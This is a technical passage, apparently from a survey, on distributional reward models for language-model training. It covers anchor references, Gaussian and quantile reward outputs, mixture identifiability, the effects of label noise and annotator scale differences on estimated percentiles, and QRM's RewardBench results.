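Anchors avoid both the independence assumption and the bell curve. Suppose every judge values a reference response at t. A judge prefers response a to the reference exactly when U_a is above t, so

$$P(a\succ \text{reference})=P(U_a>t)=1-F_a(t)$$

where F_a(t) is the share of judges who value a at t or less. (If some judges value a at exactly t, half of them count as preferring it.) Since the reference is worth the same to everyone, it doesn't matter how judges' values for different responses are correlated.

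Comparisons with a series of references therefore trace the cumulative curve from one end to the other. To find a quantile, pick a share of judges and read off the corresponding value. If 20% of judges value *a* at 3 or less and 30% value it at 4 or less, the 0.25 quantile lies between 3 and 4, and a reference at 3.5 would narrow the range.

The table compares three reward distributions with anchors at 3, 5 and 7. The first two belong to responses that are indistinguishable when compared only with an opponent at 5. The third is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the first.

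| Judges' values for the response | Beats anchor at 3 | Beats anchor at 5 | Beats anchor at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 2, half 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 4 to 6 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The anchors at 3 and 7 are enough to distinguish the three responses. The difference between a response's two win rates is the share of judges who place it between the anchors, which is 0%, 100% and 50% respectively. No judge places the first response there, so the judges must form at least two groups. The win rates don't show whether those groups are at 2 and 8 or at 0 and 10, or whether the lower group is divided. Detecting each further peak requires an anchor in the gap between it and its neighbour.

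In practice, judges will disagree somewhat about the references. If each reference's value varies independently between judges with a standard deviation of s, the win rates trace the response's distribution blurred by s. The peaks at 2 and 8 become bell curves with standard deviation s, which merge into a single peak once s reaches 3, half the distance between them. Judges must therefore agree much more about the references than about the responses being measured.

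If judges rank the references in the same order, a developer can define a response's reward as its position in that order, even if the judges would give the references different values. Comparisons alone don't determine how different people's scales line up, so this definition sets the alignment by convention. A judge who compares a response with every reference has in effect rated it.

### Two anchors for a Gaussian reward model

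Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add anchors to a model like DPL's mean-and-variance version. They first prove that preferences alone don't identify such a model. As in DPL, the predicted win rate depends only on the gap between the two means relative to their combined spread. Adding a constant to every mean leaves this ratio unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a win rate of 76%, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

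The ambiguity is larger than this proposition suggests. People compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant and multiplier could apply to each prompt without changing any prediction. This doesn't change how responses to one prompt rank by their 5th percentiles, because those percentiles all shift and stretch together. But a developer who penalises spread during training needs to compare spread across prompts, and can't compare a standard deviation of 2 for an answer about cats with one of 4 for an answer about taxes.

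Two anchors remove the ambiguity. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judges who value a response above the thresholds t₁ and t₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which a standard normal curve has those shares below it. The standard deviation s and the mean r are then

$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=t_1+s\,z_1$$

If 84% of judges value the response above 3 and 16% value it above 7, z₁ and z₂ are about 1 and −1, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Two anchors suffice because they give two equations for the two unknowns.

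The two shares suffice only because the model assumes the distribution's shape. For the response that half the judges value at 2 and half at 8, both shares are 50%, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. If sampling error changed the shares to 51% and 49%, the estimated standard deviation would be about 80. Fang and colleagues point out that the two shares can't be equal under a Gaussian model. Near-equal shares in real data are therefore evidence against that model, and a developer could use them to look for responses with two peaks.

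The thresholds shouldn't be so close together that the two labels carry almost the same information, or so extreme that nearly every response falls on the same side. Fang and colleagues also prove that the errors in the mean and standard deviation shrink at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets, so collecting more preferences can't make up for a shortage of anchor labels. The rate slows as the number of features grows. With ten features and functions of moderate smoothness (α = 2 in their theorem), halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

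In training, each response is labeled as below both thresholds, between them or above both. The model learns from these labels and from the share of annotators who preferred each response, with a weight of 0.1 on the anchor loss. In a simulation with known normal distributions, the anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while the model trained on preferences alone didn't.

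The anchor labels for the real datasets came from three models. One was a Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters. The other two were the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness and completeness. Fang and colleagues combined the six ratings into a weighted average and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each labeller's scores.

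This departs from the theory, because the proof requires the share of judges who value a response above each threshold, but each machine gives a response a single score. The model can learn a share strictly between 0 and 1 only by pooling similar responses. The anchors therefore tie the model's spread partly to how much a machine's scores vary among those responses, and they contain no information about how much people disagree.

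The preference data contain disagreement. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have several human annotators per pair, while PersonalLLM's ten voters are reward models. But Fang and colleagues dropped every pair with a tied vote, which removes some of the cases where two peaks are most likely.

The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The models are built on two sizes of the Llama-3 language model. The Bradley–Terry column gives the accuracy of the better of two versions, one trained on vote shares and one on majority labels.

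| Training data | Model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
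| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

Adding anchors nearly always improved the Gaussian model, and by a wide margin on MultiPref. The small models reliably beat Bradley–Terry only with Skywork's labels. On PPE-P, a second benchmark based on human preferences, they beat it by at most 1.2 percentage points.

It isn't clear that identifying the spread caused these gains. Skywork's reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the small models may have improved by imitating a better judge. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same anchor labels, which would have separated the two explanations. Imitation can't fully explain the gains, since the 8B model trained on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek Flash scored 83.1%, while DeepSeek Flash itself scored 81.7%.

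Anchors also work with outputs that allow several peaks. A 2026 paper by Longze Chen and others, which Fang and colleagues name as the closest earlier work, used coarse quality labels (good, normal or bad) to train a model with fixed bins. Combining such labels with bins seems better suited to divided opinion than a Gaussian, especially if several people label each response.

### Linking answers from the same judge

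Knowing which labels came from the same judge provides information that anonymous labels can't, however many are collected. In the earlier example, two populations had identical win rates for A, B and C, but A was everyone's second choice in the first, while in the second, half the judges ranked it first and half ranked it last. If each judge compares A with B and A with C, A wins exactly one of the two comparisons with every judge in the first population. In the second, it wins both with half the judges and neither with the rest.

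Statisticians study this problem as a mixture, in which each judge belongs to one of several hidden groups and each group has its own reward for every response. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. A judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward, then repeatedly picks the next from those that remain. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett–Luce Models* (2016), Zhibing Zhao, Peter Piech and Lirong Xia proved that a mixture of k groups isn't identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses. For two groups, rankings of four responses are enough.

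Another option is to ask each judge the same question several times. Saravanan and colleagues prove that two answers per judge identify the amount of lasting disagreement as a variance, but a variance doesn't determine how many groups there are. For example, half the judges in one population might choose A 25% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. In another, an eighth of the judges might always choose A and an eighth never, while everyone else chooses A half the time. Two answers from the same judge differ 37.5% of the time in both populations.

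The two populations give identical data even with three answers per judge. A fourth answer separates them, because judges split their answers two and two 21% of the time in the first population and 28% in the second. With k groups, there are 2k − 1 unknowns for a given pair (k choice probabilities and k − 1 shares), and 2k − 1 answers per judge are enough to find them if there are no more than k groups. A developer who assumes two groups and collects three answers would find the same two peaks in both populations, even though the second has three.

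Recovering the mean takes less than recovering the shape. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities. If a user chooses A in W of d repeated comparisons, one of their methods estimates that user's utility difference as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\bigl(H_W-H_{d-W}\bigr),\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$$

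where H₀ is 0 and β measures how consistently users choose. With d = 3 and β = 1, three wins count as 1.83 and two wins as 0.5. Averaged over many users, these estimates have a bias that shrinks exponentially with d.

The number of repeats needed to rank options whose means differ by at least Δ grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the number of repeats. If we averaged ordinary maximum-likelihood estimates instead, the same reduction would multiply the number by at least on the order of a hundred.

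These individual estimates are useful only when averaged. With three repeats, every user's estimate is −1.83, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.83, so a histogram would show up to four peaks regardless of what the users valued. The repeats must also be independent, which is doubtful when people remember their previous answer.

Existing datasets rarely contain enough answers per person. As Aiyer and Shao note, the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Those votes were mostly on different prompts, so linking one person's votes requires a model of how their tastes carry over from one prompt to another.

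*One for All* (2022) provides one such model. It represents each user by a preferred point in a space of item features. Users like an item less the further it is from their point, and all users share the same measure of distance. One user's answers therefore help to interpret another's, and nobody has to answer the same question twice. The paper derives conditions on the items and on the number of comparisons per user under which the shared measure and all the users' points can be recovered. A developer could then compute a new response's value to every user and see whether the values form groups.

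### What a separate distribution for each response leaves out

Even a perfect reward distribution doesn't show who holds which view. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to DPL in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose a robot takes two steps, chosen from A, B and C, and two equally large groups of people judge them. The first group values A and B at 1 and C at 0, and the second values A and B at 0 and C at 1. All three steps then have the same reward distribution, half 0 and half 1. But taking A and then B gives the first group 2 and the second group 0, whereas B and then C gives each group 1. A model with a separate distribution for each step can't distinguish the fair plan from the unfair one.

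Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues rightly accept that this isn't a problem when a language model writes a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own distribution. But a long conversation, or a chatbot's behaviour over thousands of prompts, is closer to the robot's plan. If each answer displeases a tenth of users, it matters a great deal whether they are the same users every time.

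Their alternative learns a set of complete reward functions. It starts with random candidates and goes through the preference pairs in random order, discarding every candidate that ranks a pair wrongly, until one remains. If all the remaining candidates get a pair wrong, the method ignores that pair. It repeats this with new random orders to select more candidates, then makes small random changes to them before the next round. Scoring a response with every function in the final set would give a distribution that can have several peaks, and the set would preserve which views go together.

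The method doesn't use annotator labels, so it must group preferences by whether one reward function can satisfy them all. It can't separate the two populations that rank A, B and C differently, because both contain every possible preference in equal numbers. The peaks it finds would again depend partly on its assumptions about which reward functions are plausible.

### Fitting quantile outputs to preferences

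A model with quantile outputs could also learn from preferences directly. Two published methods come close. PURM averages the Bradley–Terry formula over two reward distributions, but both are normal. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses quantile functions with preference data, but to represent the total reward an agent expects to collect. The spread in its reward model reflects how rarely people compared a given sequence of actions, not how much they disagreed about it.

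What follows is therefore a construction and not a tested system. Let the model give each response K outputs, q₁ to q_K, and treat them as K equally likely values. The predicted win rate is the average of a smoothed comparison over all K² pairs of outputs:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_i(a)-q_j(b))/T}}$$

Training would use the same loss as DPL. The temperature T sets how sharp each comparison is. If half of a's outputs are 2, half are 8, and all of b's are 3, a's predicted win rate is 51% at T = 0.25 and 63% at T = 1. A small T represents judges who choose consistently, but it makes the comparisons so steep that most outputs get almost no gradient.

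Training with this loss can produce two peaks. Suppose all of a's outputs start close to 5, but judges prefer it only half the time to an opponent at 3 and as much as half the time to an opponent at 7. The first win rate is lower than the model predicts, so the loss pulls the outputs down. The second is higher than predicted, so the loss also pushes them up. Because the slope of the smoothed comparison is greatest near the opponent's value, the downward pull is strongest on the lowest outputs and the upward push is strongest on the highest, which splits the outputs into two groups.

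With the preference loss, the outputs must start with slightly different values. This loss contains no quantile levels, so outputs that start equal would get the same updates and stay equal. The pinball loss gives each output its own level τ, which separates them even if they start equal. Without levels, swapping two outputs does not change the preference loss. A developer would therefore assign the levels after training by sorting the values, and crossing would not be an error.

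This method keeps only the output format of quantile regression, which still lets it represent several peaks. It is no longer quantile regression because the loss never compares an output with a judge's numerical score. The formula also assumes, as DPL does, that judges' values for the two responses are independent. With two responses per prompt and 20 outputs per response, a single win rate has to constrain 40 numbers, so the remaining constraints must come from the network pooling information across similar responses.

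The same model could learn from preferences and anchor labels together, because its predicted share of judges who value a above a threshold t is the average of the smoothed comparison between each output and t. It could match shares of 50% above both 3 and 7 by placing half its outputs below 3 and half above 7, whereas the Gaussian model would need an enormous spread.

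## What does label noise do to the estimated percentiles?

Ratings and preferences contain mistakes, and a distributional reward model learns the distribution of labels, mistakes included. The mistakes often have little effect on a model that predicts only the average rating, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but they generally don't cancel in percentiles, even with unlimited data.

### Errors that cancel in the mean

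We can model a rating as y = y* + e, where y* is the judge's true value and e is an error that averages zero and is independent of everything else. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of y for given features, which is also the average of y*. The errors make this estimate less precise but don't shift it.

Suppose judges' true values for a response follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The true 0.05 quantile is 3.36, but the 0.05 quantile of the ratings is 2.67. Only 1% of judges value the response below 2.67, so the model's estimate of the 5th percentile is actually the 1st percentile of the true values.

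Errors move about 9.0% of judges' ratings from above 3.36 to below it and only 1.8% the other way, because many more judges are just above 3.36 than just below. As a result, 12.2% of the ratings fall below 3.36, and minimizing the pinball loss lowers the estimated 5th percentile until only 5% of the ratings are below it.

For small normal errors with variance σ², the shift in a quantile is approximately

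$$Q_{\text{observed}}(\tau)-Q_{\text{true}}(\tau)\approx-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{f'(Q)}{f(Q)}$$

where f is the density of true values at the quantile and f′ is its slope. Quantiles therefore move downhill, away from the nearest peak. If there is one peak, the low quantiles fall and the high ones rise, while the median stays put if the distribution is symmetric. If there are two, the quantiles on either side of the valley move into it.

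### Estimating the errors along with the quantiles

Economists have the same problem with errors in self-reported wages. In *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that such errors pull the regression coefficients at high and low quantiles towards the coefficient at the median. Each coefficient measures how much a quantile changes with a feature.

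Label noise can widen the estimated spread within each group, as in the example above, while shrinking the difference in spread between groups. In an earlier draft, Hausman, Luo and Palmer (2016) compare two groups whose true values have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise these to 1.41 and 2.24, which reduces the difference from 1 to 0.82. Errors with a standard deviation of 4 would raise them to 4.12 and 4.47, a difference of 0.35. In a reward model, noise therefore makes every response look more disputed and makes it harder to identify the responses that really are disputed.

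In a simulation by Hausman and colleagues with 100,000 observations, the true coefficient rose from 1.11 at the 0.1 quantile to 2.46 at the 0.9 quantile. When the errors had a variance of 16, ordinary quantile regression estimates averaged 1.37 and 2.11 at those quantiles, which understated the rise by almost half.

Their correction treats each observation as a true value at an unknown rank u, plus an error. The density of a rating y for features x is then

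$$g(y\mid x)=\int_0^1 f_e\bigl(y-Q(u\mid x)\bigr)\,du$$

where f_e is the density of the errors. The method looks for the quantile function Q and the error distribution that together make the data most likely. A very low rating can then count as a mistake instead of an extreme opinion, if that fits the rest of the data better. In another simulation, the average bias in two coefficients was 0.6% and 1.5% of their true size, compared with 12% and 22% for ordinary quantile regression.

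The correction assumes that the label errors average zero and have the same distribution whatever the true value and the features. It also assumes that the quantiles are linear in the features and never cross, and that at least one feature varies continuously. Roughly, the method can separate the real spread from the spread of the errors without repeated labels because the real spread changes with the features and the spread of the errors doesn't.

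Ratings of chatbot responses probably violate the assumption about errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge whose true value is 0 can only err upwards, and judges probably make more mistakes on long or technical responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a judge's state also changes during the work and systematically distorts the labels. If tired judges give lower scores, for example, the errors don't average to zero, and even a model of the mean is biased.

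When the errors are normal, the error bound on the corrected estimates shrinks only at a rate of 1/log(n), where n is the number of ratings. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of ratings, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

### How noise merges two peaks

Suppose half the judges value a response at around 3 and the other half at around 7, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The table shows the density of their ratings as the errors grow.

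| Standard deviation of the errors | Density at each peak | Density at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 2 | No separate peaks | 0.12 |

Errors with a standard deviation of 2 raise each group's standard deviation to 2.06, just over half the distance between the peaks. The ratings then have a single peak at 5, even though almost nobody's true rating is 5.

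Hausman, Luo and Palmer note that smooth noise wipes out fine detail or at least shrinks it. If we describe a density as a sum of waves, normal errors with standard deviation σ multiply a wave of length L by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$$

Peaks 4 apart depend mainly on a wave of length 4. Errors of 1 reduce that wave to 29% of its height, and errors of 2 reduce it to 0.7%. To undo errors of 2, a correction would have to magnify the remaining wave about 140 times, and it would magnify the sampling error just as much, which is why the corrected estimates improve so slowly. Because errors can hide separate peaks, a single peak in a learned distribution is weak evidence of agreement unless the errors are known to be small.

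### A few careless labels can determine a tail

Some labels don't reflect what the judge thinks. Suppose 10% of the ratings of a response are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the other 90% are all 0.9. The share of ratings below any value q under 0.9 is 0.1q, which reaches 5% at q = 0.5. The 0.05 quantile is therefore 0.5, although every judge who paid attention gave 0.9. The mean drops only from 0.9 to 0.86, and the other 18 of QRM's 19 quantiles stay at 0.9.

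More generally, let ε be the share of careless ratings. Whatever those ratings are, the observed τ-quantile lies between two quantiles of the careful ratings, at the levels

$$\frac{\tau-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\tau}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 10%, the observed median lies between the careful judges' 0.44 and 0.56 quantiles, and the observed 0.25 quantile lies between their 0.17 and 0.28 quantiles. At τ = 0.05 the lower level is negative, so careless labels can put the observed quantile anywhere below the careful judges' 0.056 quantile. A developer needs only an upper limit on ε to calculate these bounds. They are less useful if the careful judges form two camps of equal size, since the range around the median then includes scores from both.

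A share of 10% is plausible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about how language models use memory, excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Discarding low ratings just because they are unusual would be a poor substitute for such checks, since it can remove sincere ratings. If 6% of judges sincerely value the response at 0.5 and the rest at 0.9, the 0.05 quantile is also 0.5, but in this case that value is correct.

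### Flipped preferences

With pairwise labels, the simplest mistake is to mark the wrong response. Let p be the share of judges who really prefer response A to response B, and suppose each label is reversed with probability ε. A's recorded wins are the correct labels from judges who prefer A plus the reversed labels from those who prefer B:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

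At ε = 0.1, a response that everyone prefers wins 90% of its comparisons, and one that nobody prefers wins 10%.

Label noise compresses the cumulative curve that a developer traces by comparing a response with anchors, which are references of known value. If a share F(t) of judges value the response at t or less, and each label is flipped with probability ε, the recorded share is ε + (1 − 2ε)F(t). With ε = 0.1, the recorded curve runs from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1. The median is unaffected, but the value that looks like the 0.25 quantile is really the 0.19 quantile. Quantiles below 0.1 and above 0.9 cannot be read from the recorded curve, however many anchors the developer adds.

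A developer who knows ε accurately can reverse the formula to recover the true quantiles. At ε = 0.1, the true 0.05 quantile is the value where the recorded share reaches 0.14. If the developer assumed ε was 0.08, they would look for a share of 0.122 and find the 0.03 quantile instead. Assuming 0.12 would give the 0.07 quantile. If ε is unknown, a curve that levels off at 0.1 could reflect label noise, or it could equally mean that a tenth of judges value the response below every anchor.

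One way to estimate ε is to include comparisons with an obvious answer and count the mistakes. This probably underestimates ε for the rest of the data, because people make more mistakes on hard choices. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly notes that noise in preference data typically depends on the item, with complex or ambiguous prompts producing more disagreement. Its estimates of the noise in public datasets range from minor to nearly 50%. Labels reversed half the time would contain no information, so the highest estimates probably count some real disagreement as noise.

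A model with an assumed shape still produces outer quantiles, but they will be wrong. In the earlier example of a Gaussian model with anchors at 3 and 7, shares of 84% and 16% gave a standard deviation of 2. Label flips at a rate of 0.1 change the shares to 77% and 23%, which raises the estimate to 2.67.

Such noise distorts rankings much less than percentiles, because a response with a higher true win rate still has a higher recorded one as long as ε is below 0.5. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that making 25% of the labels random lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench only from 84.3% to 80.4%. A random choice between two responses is wrong half the time, so for binary labels this is equivalent to a flip rate of 12.5%. At that rate, a developer who didn't know ε couldn't recover any quantile below 0.125 or above 0.875.

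### Coarse and binary ratings

Even careful judges have to round their opinions to fit the scale. The quantiles of whole-number ratings move in jumps, so a small change in the data can change them a lot. Suppose 10% of judges rate a response 0 out of 4 and 45% rate it 2. If the share who rate it 0 or 1 falls from 26% to 24%, the 0.25 quantile jumps from 1 to 2.

Machado and Santos Silva (2005), in *Quantiles for Counts*, address this by smoothing the data artificially, a method now called jittering. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each rating, runs ordinary quantile regression on the results and rounds the estimated quantiles down. In the example, the 0.25 quantile of the jittered ratings moves only from 1.94 to 2.02. The added noise is harmless in itself because it never moves a rating into the next category.

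*Bayesian density regression for count data* (2014) warns that jittering gives poor estimates when the values are small, because the added noise dominates them. On a scale from 0 to 4, this matters mostly when judges nearly agree about a response. If 95% of judges give a 4 and 5% give a 3, the ratings have a variance of 0.05, while the added noise has a variance of 0.08.

Geraci and Farcomeni (2019), in *Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses*, avoid jittering, which adds random noise to the ratings. They assign each rating the share of judges who gave a lower rating plus half the share who gave exactly that rating, then draw straight lines between these points. Their method was more stable than jittering in their simulations and data, though they caution that this may not generalise.

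The jumps are largest for a label with two values, such as the safe-or-unsafe label among QRM's 19 attributes. If unsafe is 0 and safe is 1, the 0.05 quantile is 1 when 4% of judges call a response unsafe, and 0 whether 6% or 94% do. With a flip rate of 10%, at least a tenth of the labels for every response are "unsafe", so the 0.05 quantile is 0 even for responses that every judge considers safe.

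Every percentile of this binary label is either 0 or 1, although QRM's linear layers can output values in between. As with preferences coded as 0 and 1, the percentiles show only the share of 1s, which is also Geraci and Farcomeni's version of the median for a binary label. Reporting that share directly would be clearer.

Rounding also creates false peaks. If judges' true values are spread evenly from 1.2 to 2.8, about 19% of them give a 1, 62% a 2 and 19% a 3. The quantiles are then flat at three values and jump between them, which looks like three peaks. On a coarse scale, a category that few judges use between two that many use is better evidence of a split.

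### Judges who use the scale differently

Judges can also agree about a response but rate it differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another.

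These differences remained even though each expert could consult reference paintings for every score level. Some of the differences may reflect the paintings, because each expert judged only one of the three categories. But every category included good, medium and poor examples.

A score of 3 is above average for the strictest of these experts and below average for the most generous. Even if these two experts had identical tastes, their scores for the same painting could differ by more than a point, which a quantile model would learn as disagreement. Pooling scores from experts who mostly give 1 or 5 could also produce peaks at both ends of the distribution for a painting that others would rate 2 or 4.

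Comparisons avoid this problem, since a judge's choice doesn't depend on how they use numbers. The experts' rankings scored 0.795 when based on preferences and 0.697 when based on ratings, on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Preferences still scored higher when Zhao and colleagues used the same number of each kind of judgment.

They then combined the ratings and preferences, using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors and the preferences to order the rest. Two ways of doing this gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the anchors. But each painting gets only one score, which removes real disagreement between judges along with differences in how they use the scale. To keep the disagreement, a developer could place each judge's preferences on the anchored scale separately and then take percentiles across judges.

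With ratings alone, the usual remedy is to subtract each judge's average and divide by that judge's standard deviation. This works if the judges saw comparable responses, but it also erases real differences between, for example, a judge who finds most responses mediocre and one who is easily pleased.

### Does a distributional model address label noise?

QRM doesn't model labelling mistakes, so it estimates the percentiles of the recorded labels, errors included, and its output doesn't show which part of the spread is error. Calibrating it on held-out labels wouldn't help, because those contain the same kinds of error. Dorka writes that QRM's approach "addresses label noise", and suggests that its benchmark score reflects better handling of conflicting labels. This is plausible in one sense, because a model with several outputs doesn't have to reduce conflicting ratings to a compromise, and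 the pinball loss limits the influence of any single extreme rating.

Suppose each response has one rating, and among responses with nearly identical features, half the ratings are 0.2 and half are 0.8. QRM would learn the same two peaks in each of these cases:

| Origin of the two peaks | Two judges rate the same response | One judge rates it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Half the judges value every response at 0.2 and half at 0.8 | Ratings differ half the time | Ratings never differ |
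| Everyone values every response at 0.5 and errs by 0.3 in either direction | Ratings differ half the time | Ratings differ half the time |
| Half the responses are worth 0.2 to everyone and half are worth 0.8, but the features don't show which | Ratings never differ | Ratings never differ |

The last two columns show data that would distinguish the cases, but a dataset with one label per response contains neither.

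Many datasets collect several labels and then keep only the majority's choice. This reduces random error, but in the same way it makes judges appear to agree more than they do. If 70% of judges prefer A, a majority of three judges prefers A 78% of the time, and a majority of five prefers it 84% of the time.

### What repeats, identities and noise models can separate

If the three sources of spread are independent, the variance of a single rating is the sum of their variances:

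$$V=V_{\text{response}}+V_{\text{judge}}+V_{\text{error}}$$

V_response is the variation between responses that the features don't capture, V_judge is lasting disagreement between judges about the same response, and V_error is random error. When two judges rate the same response, their ratings share only the first source of variation, so the covariance is V_response. When one judge rates the same response twice, the ratings also share the second source, so the covariance is V_response + V_judge. If the total variance is 0.09 and these covariances are 0.03 and 0.07, then 0.03 comes from missing features, 0.04 from disagreement and 0.02 from error.

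Having several judges label each response is therefore enough to isolate what the features miss. Some of the datasets that Fang and colleagues used already have several judges per comparison. Separating error from disagreement, however, requires the same judge to label the same item more than once, and datasets with such repeats are rarer.

People contradict themselves fairly often when they judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each label is flipped independently with probability ε, two labels for the same pair agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% agreement implies a flip rate of 20%. The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, but they repeated their judgments within the same phase of the work, when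 they were more likely to remember their earlier answers.

The 20% is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it counts every change of mind as an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some labels express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on context, and some no preference at all. In the last case there is no true value to recover, so it isn't clear what a corrected percentile would describe.

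Annotator identities also help, because they link each annotator's labels across responses. An annotator who scores everything a point lower than others do is probably strict, and one whose labels are unrelated to anyone else's is probably careless. But people with unusual tastes can look careless too. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) addresses this by using information about which group each annotator belongs to.

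Their model assumes that every item has one correct label for each group. An annotator gives the group's label with a personal probability θ, and otherwise gives a label unrelated to the item. Someone who often disagrees with the rest of the group gets a low θ, while a group whose members together disagree with the majority keeps its own label.

Ivey and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. Its estimates of the annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model that assumes one correct label for everyone. Ivey's model recovered the minority's labels less accurately than the majority's, mainly because there were so few minority labels. With five labels per item, about a third of items would have none from the minority.

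The model also overestimated disagreement when it was rare and underestimated it when it was common. Because it allows only one correct label per group, it treats any difference of taste within a group as noise. Filtering ratings this way before fitting percentiles would keep the peaks that match recorded groups but might remove the others.

Some methods use a rule to decide which labels are errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and treats the remaining variation as disagreement. In its example, one annotator labels a pair of responses good and normal, another labels them good and bad, and both prefer the same response. This definition of disagreement doesn't cover annotators who prefer opposite responses, the conflict most likely to produce two peaks in the reward distribution.

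Others build reliability into the choice model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) multiplies the difference in reward by a factor s that depends on the judge:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The rewards and each judge's factor s have to be estimated together. If the rewards of two responses differ by 1, a judge with s = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge with a negative s usually picks the worse one, which the paper describes as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But the model gives all judges the same rewards, so it would describe someone who sincerely has the opposite taste the same way.

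## Do the learned distributions match human disagreement, and do they score responses better?

Most tests of reward models check whether the better of two responses gets the higher score. For QRM, that score is the average of the percentiles it predicts. Testing whether the percentiles themselves are right requires several judgments of the same response, which few datasets contain.

### QRM on RewardBench

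Dorka used RewardBench to compare QRM with ArmoRM, which has the same design but predicts one number per attribute, and with the Bradley–Terry model that supplies QRM's frozen features.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83.6 |

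Percentiles can't explain most of QRM's lead over the Bradley–Terry model, because ArmoRM doesn't use them and still scores 7.2 points higher than that model. The lead may also be a little smaller than it looks. The Bradley–Terry model's four category scores average 84.7, but its overall score is given as 83.6, while the overall scores of QRM and ArmoRM match their category averages. The lower figure may include a fifth category that Dorka left out.

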